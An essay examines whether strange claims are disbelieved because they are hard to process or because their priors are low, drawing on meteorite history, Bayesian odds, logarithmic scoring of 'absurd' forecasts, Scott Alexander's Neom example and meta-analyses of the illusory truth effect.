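# The Absurdity Heuristic: Are Strange Ideas Disbelieved Because They Are Hard to Process?

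## Two explanations of why strange claims are disbelieved

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim's surface strangeness as a sign that the claim is false. The habit rests on felt absurdity, the immediate impression that a claim is too strange to be true. Almost everyone relies on this impression, and it saves them from having to investigate every report of a haunted house or a perpetual motion machine. It has also led careful people to dismiss claims that were true.

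Stones falling from the sky are a case of the latter. Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, recounts that most eighteenth-century scholars thought the idea ridiculous. In 1790 Andreas Xavier Stütz, assistant director of the imperial natural history collection in Vienna, had a notarised account of a stone that a brick worker had seen fall in Bavaria, and sworn testimony from seven witnesses to a fall of iron in Croatia. He thought something real lay behind the stories, but he also thought it unpardonable to believe such "fairy tales" in an enlightened age, and suggested that lightning had produced the metal. Four years later the German physicist Ernst Chladni gathered 18 reports of witnessed falls and argued that the objects came from space; critics accused him of trusting folk tales. Chemical work published in 1802 showed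 that the fallen stones closely resembled one another and differed from the known rocks of the Earth's crust. In April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy, which convinced the last sceptics.

Strange claims are also sometimes believed when they are false. In the autumn of 1726 Mary Toft, a poor woman from Godalming in Surrey, appeared to give birth to rabbits, in pieces, in front of a series of doctors. Nathaniel St André, surgeon and anatomist to the royal household, believed her and published a pamphlet that Linda Hall Library's *Mary Toft* dates to 3 December. Within days a porter reported that her family had asked him to smuggle in dead rabbits. According to Hogan's *A hare-raising tale* (2018), Toft confessed under the threat of an operation. The historian Karen Harvey argues in History Today's *The Great Rabbit Birthing Hoax* that most of the doctors were sceptical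 throughout and kept examining Toft because they wanted proof before they denounced her.

Scholarly theory was a poor guide in both cases. An ancient medical theory held that a pregnant woman's thoughts could imprint themselves on the foetus, which made the rabbits somewhat plausible. Aristotle and Newton both held that no small bodies exist beyond the Moon, which ruled out the stones. The feeling of absurdity also seems to have been similar, since people laughed at both claims.

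The feeling that a claim is absurd could arise because strange claims are hard to take in and people mistake the difficulty for falsehood. Or it could be a quick and mostly sound judgement that claims of this sort rarely turn out true. Someone who accepts the first explanation has reason to discount the feeling, while someone who accepts the second has reason to treat it as information.

### Heuristics and biases

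A heuristic is a simple rule that replaces a hard question with an easier one whose answer is usually close enough. A bias is an error that goes in the same direction each time. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) uses an example from eyesight to explain how the two are connected. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity, because within any one scene more distant objects look less sharp. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on clear days. The same rule leads to both errors because haze, or the lack of it, changes how sharp things look without changing how far away they are.

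A heuristic therefore need not be a bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, makes the same distinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). He describes heuristics as quick methods that give good approximate answers in many cases, and biases as the systematic errors that these methods also cause. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) go further in *Heuristic decision making*, a research review which found that ignoring some information can produce more accurate judgements than weighing all of it, for instance when outcomes are hard to predict and samples are small. They argue that only testing can show how well a given heuristic performs.

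Absurdity bias is the error people make when they let the absurdity heuristic override better information, or use it where it does not work. The essay *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and concludes that he need not think about the question further. Stütz is a harder case. He did think further, and he had testimony that he found hard to explain away. But the tradition he distrusted also included rains of blood, milk and flesh, and "thunderstones" that turned out to be fossils and prehistoric axe heads. Someone who rejected everything in that tradition would have been right far more often than wrong.

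### Difficulty as a cause of disbelief

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to take in, and disfluency is how difficult it feels. Sharp print and a familiar accent make a statement easier to perceive, while a coherent story or some knowledge of the subject makes it easier to understand. Disfluent claims also tend to be unfamiliar and implausible. A claim is unfamiliar if a person has not encountered it, or anything like it, before. It is implausible if it fits poorly with what the person already believes about the world. A remark about the mayor of a town one has never heard of is unfamiliar but quite plausible, while the claim that the Moon is made of cheese is familiar but implausible.

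In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz (2018) explains how difficulty could lead to disbelief. People readily notice that thinking has become hard, but they are poor at telling why. The feeling is much the same whether the argument is incoherent, the light is bad, or the reader is tired, so people fall back on whatever explanation the task suggests. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people who read instructions for an exercise routine in an awkward font expected the exercise itself to be demanding. If the experimenters had asked whether the instructions were accurate, the same difficulty might have led people to doubt them.

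Judging a claim's truth by how easy it is to process is a heuristic with some validity. Novel material is harder to process than familiar material, and so is material that contradicts itself or clashes with what the reader knows. Schwarz writes that people stumble and slow down over information that is inconsistent with their other beliefs. The heuristic goes wrong in the same way as the judgement of distance, when something irrelevant, such as the print, changes the cue. The disfluency penalty is the amount by which difficulty of processing lowers a claim's judged truth beyond what the evidence warrants.

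### Prior odds and evidence

The rival explanation uses two terms from probability theory. The prior probability of a claim is how likely it is before one considers the evidence at hand. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it is equally probable either way.

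Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest when one works with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates them with a medical test. Suppose one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds of sickness to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43% (own arithmetic), so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

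The effect is far stronger when the condition is rare. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects about one person in 15,000. A certain eye feature occurs in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 10, which is much stronger evidence than Yudkowsky's test provides, yet a person with the feature has only about one chance in 1,500 of having the syndrome (own arithmetic). A doctor who sees the feature can therefore doubt the diagnosis without being closed-minded.

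If felt absurdity is a compressed prior, someone who dismisses a strange report is doing roughly what this doctor does. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which people associate with Laplace and Carl Sagan, rests on the same reasoning. The prior can still be wrong, and someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a bad prior can stay wrong for a long time. Stütz's prior for falling stones was very low because he, like nearly everyone, held a false belief about what exists in space.

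Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment that poses a problem for the view that people have good priors. Participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that they came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher for those told that engineers were the majority, but the two groups gave essentially the same judgements. Both groups answered 50% even for a sketch written to be uninformative, though people who saw no sketch correctly answered 70% and 30%.

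People in this experiment ignored a prior the experimenters had just given them, because they judged by representativeness, or how closely a sketch resembled the stereotype. The blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* treats the absurdity heuristic as the reverse of this habit, since an event seems less probable the less it resembles what typically happens. I don't think the experiment refutes the idea of a compressed prior.

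A feeling of absurdity would come from a lifetime of watching what does and does not happen, which is different from reading a proportion on an instruction sheet. But the feeling may be a crude summary of that experience, and what feels like "that almost never happens" may often be closer to "that is not like the things I know".

### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict that people will disbelieve strange claims, so the disbelief alone cannot show which one is correct. They differ in what they predict will change people's minds.

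If people disbelieve strange claims because the claims are hard to process, they should believe a claim more whenever it becomes easier or more familiar, even without new evidence. Clearer print and repetition should both increase belief, in false claims as well as true ones. The truth effect, in which people judge repeated statements truer than new ones, fits this prediction. The effect of difficulty should also disappear once people recognise its source. Schwarz cites work in which readers who realised that a hard-to-read font was slowing them down no longer let the difficulty affect their judgement of what they were reading about.

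If people disbelieve strange claims because of their low prior probability, their beliefs should change only with evidence. A claim should be just as credible in bad handwriting as in clear type, and repeating it should not make it more credible unless the repetition adds information. People should still disbelieve that a woman gave birth to rabbits, however easy the sentence is to read.

That condition about information matters because hearing a claim again is sometimes informative. People meet widely shared beliefs more often than eccentric ones, so familiarity is a fallible sign that many others agree. Schwarz describes an experiment that comes close to separating repetition from information. Participants watched a group discussion and estimated how many people shared an opinion voiced in it. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57%, those who heard it from three different speakers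 estimated 72%, and those who heard one speaker repeat it three times estimated 67%. A higher estimate is reasonable after hearing three speakers, since they provide more evidence than one, but a single speaker's repetition produced an increase two thirds as large (own arithmetic). The participants were estimating popularity, not truth, but the design shows how one might measure the separate effects of repetition and information.

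Both causes can operate at once, and they may not even be rivals at every step. A claim that clashes with what someone knows is harder to process for that very reason, so difficulty could be the form in which a low prior makes itself felt. The useful question is how much each contributes. One simple way to write the mixed case, offered only as an illustration, is to add a factor to Bayes' rule:

judged odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × d

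Here d stands for the effect of ease or difficulty of processing that has no bearing on whether the claim is true. If only priors and evidence matter, d is 1. If there is also a disfluency penalty, d is below 1. In Yudkowsky's example, if a badly printed report of the patient's test result makes d one half, the judged odds of sickness drop from 3:4 to 3:8, and the probability from 43% to about 27% (own arithmetic), though the test result is the same.

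Estimates of d will depend on how the experimenters present the claims. Schwarz notes that people respond more to changes in fluency than to a constant level of it, so an experiment should find a larger effect if each participant reads both easy and hard statements than if each reads only one kind. Either design could be closer to ordinary life, because people usually meet a strange claim among ordinary ones, which provides a contrast, but may then think about it in isolation for a long time.

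The estimate cannot come from history. Marvin writes that witnesses saw four more falls of stones between 1794 and 1798, and that the news spread widely. Each fall was new evidence for Chladni's claim, but it also made the idea of falling stones a little less outlandish to anyone who read about it. To separate the two effects, someone has to make a claim easier to take in without changing the evidence for it.

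## The absurdity heuristic and when it becomes a bias

Yudkowsky described the absurdity heuristic in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), partly as a follow-up to a post by the economist Robin Hanson about what we can infer from how easy something is to imagine. He calls the heuristic the mirror image of judging by representativeness. An event can seem improbable because it is so untypical, and he gives the examples of an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking.

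The reasons to doubt these examples differ, even though the examples feel alike. The laws of thermodynamics make an unscrambling egg so improbable that nobody will ever see one. No law of physics rules out a thinking machine in that way, and someone who found the idea absurd in 2007 was judging by the machines they knew.

Yudkowsky also suspects that people react more strongly to absurdity when it would ruin a plan or suggests that someone is cheating them. For example, "I saw a little blue man yesterday" would provoke a weaker reaction than a claim that a little blue man will catch the speaker when he jumps off a cliff, or will bring a pot of gold in exchange for your wallet. He thinks this may be why people object so violently to projections of future technology. Such a difference would fit his guess that the brain has a separate mechanism for detecting absurdity, but he has no experiment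 to support it. A simpler explanation is that the cliff claim is less probable than the reported sighting, because it requires the blue man to exist, to turn up on time and to be strong enough to catch the speaker.

### Three circumstances in which it misleads

Most objects don't fall upward, so someone who dismisses every report of one that does will usually be right, though helium balloons are an exception. Yudkowsky names three circumstances in which people can predict such exceptions and the heuristic becomes absurdity bias: when they know a law that should override their surface impression, when they have abstract evidence that should override it, and when the surface features of a process change too much for the impression to be useful.

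The balloon is a case where the law is known. Air pushes a balloon upward with a force equal to the weight of the air it displaces. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium less than 0.2, so each litre of helium can lift roughly one gram. The balloon rises if its rubber weighs less than the total lift. This calculation relies on the same gravity that makes stones fall, and anyone who can do it doesn't need the rule that things fall down. Yudkowsky worries that people may not trust the calculation until they see the balloon go up.

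He gives a historical example of this circumstance. In 1913 the American inventor Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for selling stock in the Radio Telephone Company. His accusers called it absurd and deliberately misleading to say that the human voice would cross the Atlantic "before many years". A jury acquitted him, and in 1915 engineers at AT&T sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

The example fits less neatly than the balloon, since nobody in 1913 could calculate the date of a transatlantic call. But Marconi had sent telegraph signals across the ocean in 1901, and inventors had already transmitted speech over shorter distances, so the remaining problem was power and amplification. The accused man was also asking the public for money, and Yudkowsky expects absurdity to provoke the strongest reaction in that situation. It was reasonable to suspect stock promoters, but the accusers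 mistakenly treated the physics as part of the evidence of fraud.

Yudkowsky gives a medical example of neglecting abstract evidence. He says studies show that marginal spending on medicine, the last portion of what a country spends, has no net effect on health. People who can't accept this because "everyone knows" that medicine cures people are showing absurdity bias. Stütz did something similar when he set aside sworn testimony about falling stones.

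This circumstance is the hardest to diagnose. Someone might reject the medical finding because they have read the studies and think them badly designed, which isn't absurdity bias. Yudkowsky concedes that people neglect abstract evidence for many reasons and thinks it worth separating out the cases where a sense of absurdity is responsible, but he doesn't say how. Distrusting abstract arguments isn't always foolish, either. A commenter on the post suggests that absurdity seems to people like a direct and reliable sign, while abstract reasoning seems prone to error and overconfidence. If an argument has ten steps, each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 60% (own arithmetic). A reader who lowers their confidence in its conclusion accordingly is reasoning well. The bias begins when they lower it further than the weakness of the argument warrants.

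In the last of Yudkowsky's circumstances, the cue has stopped working and people have no better information. He thinks this is normal for long-range forecasts, because the surface rules of life change over fifty years. But he thinks some rules still hold, and that these are deeper and more exact than the ones people sense intuitively. He writes that no twentieth-century event that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth is known to have violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850.

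A commenter objected that nuclear reactions violate the law of conservation of energy as physicists understood it in the 1850s. A reactor that converts one gram of mass releases about 90 trillion joules (own arithmetic), and to a physicist of that time the energy would have seemed to come from nowhere. The law survived because Einstein's equation allowed physicists to count mass as a form of energy. So the example supports a weaker conclusion, that deep laws outlast surface regularities, though physicists sometimes have to restate the laws. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky leaves open the most interesting question, which surface rules are stable and for how long. Many last fifty years, and a forecaster who doesn't know which ones will can't tell in advance whether a sense of absurdity will be useful.

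### Is "absurd" a worse answer than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky also makes the much stronger claim that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy here means spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, as someone who knows nothing would. For a yes-or-no question, that is 50% each way.

The claim is testable in principle, because forecasters have a standard way of comparing probabilities with outcomes. The logarithmic score charges a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what actually happened:

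cost = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Scores are measured in bits, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% scores exactly 1 bit whatever happens. People minimise their expected score by stating what they really believe, and confident mistakes carry a severe penalty.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to every claim they call absurd. When such a claim turns out false, they pay −log₂(0.99), or 0.0145 bits. When it turns out true, they pay −log₂(0.01), or 6.64 bits. If a share f of the claims come true, their average cost equals that of "I don't know" when

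6.64f + 0.0145(1 − f) = 1

This gives f ≈ 0.149. Calling claims absurd therefore scores better than assigning each one a 50% probability, unless more than about 15% of them come true. The same calculation for other probabilities gives the following results (all arithmetic is my own):

| Probability given to "absurd" claims | Cost of each false claim (bits) | Cost of each true claim (bits) | Share that must come true for 50% to do as well |
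|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 3.32 | 26.8% |
| 1% | 0.0145 | 6.64 | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 9.97 | 10.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 7.5% |
| 0 | 0 | unlimited | any at all |

Yudkowsky says that people who used the heuristic "ruled out" the actual outcomes. If that means they gave those outcomes a probability of zero, he is right as soon as one absurd thing happens, but the same criticism would apply to anyone who was ever certain and wrong. If people who say "absurd" mean something like 1%, he is right only if more than one absurd claim in seven came true, and he gives no count.

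One commenter defended him with an example. Suppose "absurd" means a 1% probability, and nine out of ten claims called absurd are false. Then the forecaster loses far more on the one true claim than they gain on the nine false ones. That is correct compared with saying 10%, since over the ten claims a forecaster who says 1% loses 6.8 bits and one who says 10% loses 4.7. But a forecaster who says 50% loses 10 (own arithmetic). So people who call claims absurd can be overconfident and still do better than someone who says 50% because they know nothing.

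The comparison also depends on how the outcomes are divided. If a forecaster in 1913 had asked only whether voices would cross the Atlantic by radio, maximum entropy would have given 50%. If they had listed four possibilities, such as radio, cable, some other means and none at all, it would have given radio 25%. Against that 25% baseline, someone who says 1% does worse once about 8% of such claims come true, and with ten possibilities the figure is about 4% (own arithmetic). With a hundred possibilities, maximum entropy also gives 1%, so "I don't know" and "absurd" are the same forecast. Finer divisions therefore make Yudkowsky's claim easier to satisfy, but only because they make "I don't know" more dismissive. He doesn't specify a division, so his claim may be true under one and false under another.

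The most damaging objection is that the evidence is highly selected. A commenter agreed that the heuristic did badly on things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but pointed out that the relevant set is every prediction that people in 1900 would have found absurd, including those that never came true. Suppose people made 1,000 absurd predictions, of which 50 came true, and later generations remember all 50 successes but only 50 of the 950 failures. Half of the remembered predictions came true, but the real rate was 5% (own arithmetic), well below the 15% that Yudkowsky would need. Another commenter quoted Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

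The commenter who raised the selection problem also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half were right or nearly right. The list doesn't measure the heuristic either, because it contained what its compilers expected, not what others found absurd. A fair test would need claims that people were recorded calling absurd before anyone knew the outcome. Old collections of technology forecasts come closest to this.

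Looking back years later, the same commenter distinguished two meanings of "absurd." The word can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility, or that its probability is below 1% or 0.1%. He thought surface implausibility was surely some evidence against a claim, but agreed that it could never by itself justify such a low probability for a claim about the distant future. This seems the most defensible version of Yudkowsky's point. On this version, the heuristic can reasonably lower a probability, and the mistake is lowering it too far.

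### Where to stop arguing

A forecaster can work out how heavily the score penalises a wrong dismissal, but not which claims deserve a closer look. The blogger Scott Alexander takes up that problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. In August 2022 he had written *Neom Neom Neom*, which mocked a city the Saudi government was planning in the desert. Its centrepiece, The Line, was to be a structure 500 metres tall, 200 metres wide and 170 kilometres long. PIF, the sovereign wealth fund that owns the project, announced in *Saudi Arabia’s NEOM to deliver urban community-of-the-future at THE LINE* that The Line would eventually house nine million people.

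A reader, Alexandros M, complained that Alexander was relying on the absurdity heuristic. Alexander agreed, and noted that he believes things many people find absurd, such as the multiverse and the risk from AI, so he needed a reason why mockery was acceptable in this case.

His reason is that every argument rests on a judgement of absurdity at some point. Suppose he had calculated that The Line would cost ten times its budget. The calculation would assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could research Saudi construction costs to support that, but he would then be assuming that the Saudis aren't hiding some amazing building technology. His only argument against a hidden technology is that it would be absurd, and any other argument he found would have assumptions of its own.

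Real figures illustrate the first step of this regress. The Line's outer dimensions enclose 17 billion cubic metres, so a budget of $1 trillion, the top of the range Alexander mentions, allows about $59 per cubic metre, or $118 if half the volume is open space (own arithmetic). Ordinary tall buildings cost several times as much per cubic metre. But to conclude that the plan is impossible, one still has to assume that nobody has found a way to build at that price.

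Alexander is right that the chain has to end somewhere, but an unargued assumption need not be a judgement of absurdity. People assume that steel will cost roughly the same next month without feeling that the alternative is ridiculous. Some stopping places are also safer than others. Construction firms work in many countries and their engineers talk, so it is much safer to assume that no one is hiding a revolutionary building method than to assume that a very strange building can't exist. Someone who stops after the cost calculation still relies on an unargued premise, but is much less likely to be wrong.

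Alexander thinks that when the goal is communication, a writer may stop at the first level the audience accepts. His readers, and even Alexandros, already doubted that Neom would work. He objects to writers who claim to settle a dispute and then fall back on ridicule. When he was young, a friend recommended a book of supposed scientific evidence for extrasensory perception, and the sceptical replies he found online consisted of jeering. He also worries that readers who already doubted Neom will count his agreement as additional evidence, and thinks he owes it to them not to exaggerate how much thought went into his view.

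None of this helps someone who is thinking alone. They have to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish questioning all of them. Alexander finds Yudkowsky's three circumstances true but of limited use, since they cover the rare occasions when someone else presents clear facts that contradict the intuition. He says he has only parts of a "mediocre answer" to the harder question of when to go looking for facts.

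He first suggests calibration, which means making predictions and checking how often they come true. If claims that someone gives a 1% chance come true a third of the time, that person is stopping too soon. On the logarithmic score, they would lose an average of about 2.2 bits per claim, more than twice the loss from saying "I don't know" (own arithmetic). An error that large would show up within ten or twenty predictions, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. If someone's "1%" claims come true 3% of the time, a sample of 100 would still contain at most one true claim about a fifth of the time (own arithmetic). Forecasts about the distant future also may not resolve within a lifetime.

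Alexander also recommends reconsidering when a trusted person asks, though he had earlier called it a coward's way out to define rationality as a social process, like answering a child's question about a maths problem with "ask a grown-up". The advice is sensible but works only if the people one trusts find different things absurd. It goes with another habit, thoroughly fact-checking something now and then even when one is sure of it. A single person who does this will rarely find a mistake, but Alexander hopes that if everyone does it, someone will find each idea wrongly dismissed as absurd and tell the rest.

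Alexander's remaining suggestion is to ask why a claim has come to one's attention. Someone who thinks, for no reason, that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 can dismiss the thought. "Neom is possible" deserves scrutiny only because the Saudi government says so, and anyone who calls it absurd should be able to explain why a government would waste $500 billion on it. Alexander blames a megalomaniac ruler and subordinates who are afraid to disagree.

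In terms of Bayes' rule, if such a ruler would announce the project whether or not it could work, the announcement's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is hardly evidence. Alexander admits that this amounts to explaining away an opponent's belief by its motives. He says he hates this way of arguing and that it always fails, but he could offer nothing better.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests a consideration missing from Alexander's list. The commenter calls a proposition "absurd" only if it contradicts a fundamental organising principle of some system of thought, so that accepting it would put the whole system in doubt. Such a proposition may well be false, but it matters a great deal if it is true. Any evidence for it therefore deserves slow and explicit attention, because the urge to dismiss it will be strong. On this view, how far to investigate a claim should depend partly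 on what is at stake, as well as on how improbable the claim seems.

### What became of Neom

Alexander did more in 2022 than his own account suggests. He calculated that a train crossing The Line in the promised 20 minutes would have to travel at about 500 kilometres an hour without stopping, and that the line would need 85 stations if nobody is to walk much more than a kilometre. Stopping for one minute at each station would add up to 85 minutes (own arithmetic). He also published a probability of less than 1% that Saudi Arabia would complete a structure of at least 100 by 100 by 1,000 metres before 2040. He gave a 5% chance that an ordinary rich visitor would be able to ski in 2030 at Trojena, Neom's planned mountain resort, in something close to its advertised form, and a 75% chance that the project would have at least 50,000 people in 2030, in whatever form it then took.

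Since then the Saudi government has scaled the project back without formally abandoning it. According to L'Orient Today's *Saudi investment official says Neom projects delayed not cancelled*, the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said in April 2026 that finishing The Line by 2030 would be good but was "not a must have". The fund kept Neom as one of six priority areas in its 2026–30 strategy. But Neom's contractors had already lost major work, including tunnelling contracts for The Line and a $5 billion contract for dams at Trojena, according to Foreman's *Public Investment Fund backs Neom*.

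In May, *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that NEOM had postponed further work on The Line until after 2030 at the earliest and was substantially redesigning it. They also said that Trojena would receive no new investment before then. Two sources later told Reuters that the government had indefinitely shelved a World Cup stadium planned for The Line (*Saudi Arabia shelves 2034 World Cup venue NEOM Stadium*, The Jerusalem Post, 4 October 2026). Al-Rumayyan denies that any project has been cancelled.

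The forecast about Trojena therefore looks very likely to prove right, and the one about the large structure is on track so far, with more than thirteen years to run. This is only weak evidence for Alexander's intuition. Both forecasts concern a single project, chosen because it was ridiculous, and Martin attributes the retreat to budget deficits and weak foreign investment as well as to doubts about feasibility. Neom was also a favourable case for the heuristic, because the price and speed of large-scale construction change slowly, whereas radio in de Forest's day was changing from year to year.

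Alexander gave 75% to the forecast that is now most in doubt. Martin reports that NEOM's executives once expected 1.5 million residents by 2030, cut this to 300,000 and now aim for up to 100,000. Alexander's threshold of 50,000 was a small fraction of the original plan and did not sound absurd.

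## Ease of processing as a sign of truth

Psychologists know much more about claims that are easy to process, such as Alexander's forecast of 50,000 residents, than about claims that feel absurd. In a typical experiment, they make some dull statements about opera or metals easier to process and measure whether people believe those more. If strange claims are hard to believe because they are hard to process, people should believe the easier statements more.

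### Repeated statements

The experiments began with *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977). Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one they went through 60 plausible statements and marked on a scale how confident they were in the truth or falsity of each. Few college students would have known the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one was that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest marsupial. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose toward "true", whether or not they were true, while ratings of the others did not change.

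Participants may have remembered the statements and reasonably taken this as a sign that other people believe them. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, distinguish this route from one in which people need not remember the earlier encounter, but find the statement easier to process and treat that ease as a sign of truth.

Begg and colleagues (1992) tested ease of processing against memory for a statement's source. Participants heard some statements from a man and others from a woman, and were told that one of them gave only true statements and the other only false ones. Anyone who later remembered that a statement came from the false source had a reason to reject it. Yet participants called statements from the false source true more often than statements they had never heard. Begg and colleagues concluded that people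 had forgotten the source and were judging the statements by how easy they were to process.

Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, estimated the roles of recollection and ease of processing separately. They used a model in which each answer results from unseen steps, such as recollecting a statement or finding it easy to process, and estimated how often each step occurred from the pattern of answers. They attribute the truth effect to both deliberate recollection and an automatic gain in ease.

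### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 measurements from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant's average rating of repeated statements would exceed another's average rating of new statements about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect (own arithmetic). An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, covering 51 studies up to 2006, gave figures between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on the method.

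The estimate of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias. Small studies reported larger effects than large ones, as one would expect if researchers left small studies with disappointing results in the drawer, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the truth effect reported significant results. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues fitted a line of the form

observed effect = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

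The standard error is large in small studies and shrinks towards zero as studies grow, so b₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. They warn that the method is less accurate when studies differ greatly, as these do. They rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because few researchers had registered their plans in advance. The other 139 did not report significantly larger effects.

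The average conceals large differences between kinds of experiment. These are some of the separate estimates from Ye and colleagues, which they have not adjusted for other differences between the studies:

| Kind of experiment | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
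| At first exposure, people only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| At first exposure, people did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| At first exposure, people judged the statement's truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Some sign that it was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Some sign that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

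Begg's result looks unusual next to the last row. When participants had some sign at the first exposure that a statement was false, they later rated it, on average, as less true than a new one. In 16 of the 40 measurements the sign was an unreliable source, as in Begg's experiment, and the effect for these was −0.73. People apparently remember who was unreliable more often than the 1992 experiment suggests. Labels saying that a statement was false or disputed did much less to lower ratings, with an effect of 0.04, though this rests on only five measurements.

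Repetition did little to make a statement more believable to people who had judged its truth when they first encountered it. Laughing at a claim is also a judgement of its truth, so someone who scoffed at a report of falling stones may have been harder to win over by repetition than someone who read it idly. But the protection doesn't seem to last. Ye and colleagues cite work in which it disappeared after about two days, and Hasher's participants judged every statement in the first session and still found repeated statements more believable two weeks later.

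Most of the gain comes early. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure but true statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked about their truth a week later. In the first experiment, 51 people gave repeated statements an average of 4.49 on a six-point scale and new ones 3.76. Ratings kept rising with the number of viewings, but along a logarithmic curve:

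rating = a + b × log(n + 1)

where n is the number of earlier viewings. On such a curve it takes three earlier viewings to add twice as much as one did, and fifteen to add four times as much (own arithmetic). A strange claim would thus lose a good part of its strangeness the first time somebody hears it.

The size of the effect limits how much disbelief it can explain. A standard conversion turns 0.37 standard deviations into an odds ratio of e^(0.37 × π/√3), or about 2 (own arithmetic). This is probably too high for a single judgement, because participants' averages vary less than their individual answers. In the mixed version of Bayes' rule given earlier, d would then be at most about 2 for a claim that someone has heard before. That would raise a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of one in a thousand to only about two in a thousand (own arithmetic). Researchers also disagree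 about whether repetition increases belief in extremely implausible statements at all.

Some people might be much more susceptible than this average suggests, but the evidence on that is poor. Studies have tested whether intelligence, a taste for deliberation or a dislike of uncertainty changes the effect, and they contradict each other. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, blame unreliable measurement. They express an experiment's reliability as

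reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

where L is the number of statements of each kind that a person rates, and γ is the spread of real differences between people divided by the random variation in one person's answers. With γ at 0.3 and 20 statements of each kind, reliability is 0.47, and a true correlation of 0.30 with some perfectly measured trait would appear as about 0.21. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 67 statements of each kind (own arithmetic, with an invented γ). A finding that thoughtful people are just as susceptible as everyone else may therefore mean only that the test was too short.

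### Print

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but it also leaves memories. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied ease without repetition. They had 229 undergraduates judge whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in colours that were easier to read (blue and red) or harder (green, yellow and light blue). Participants called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

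The colour of a sentence about Osorno is unrelated to where Osorno is, so this is the cleanest evidence that ease by itself can raise belief. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process should have the same effect. Rhyme seems to do so, since in work by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh that Reber and Unkelbach cite, people rated "birds of a feather flock together" as more accurate than a version ending in "flock conjointly".

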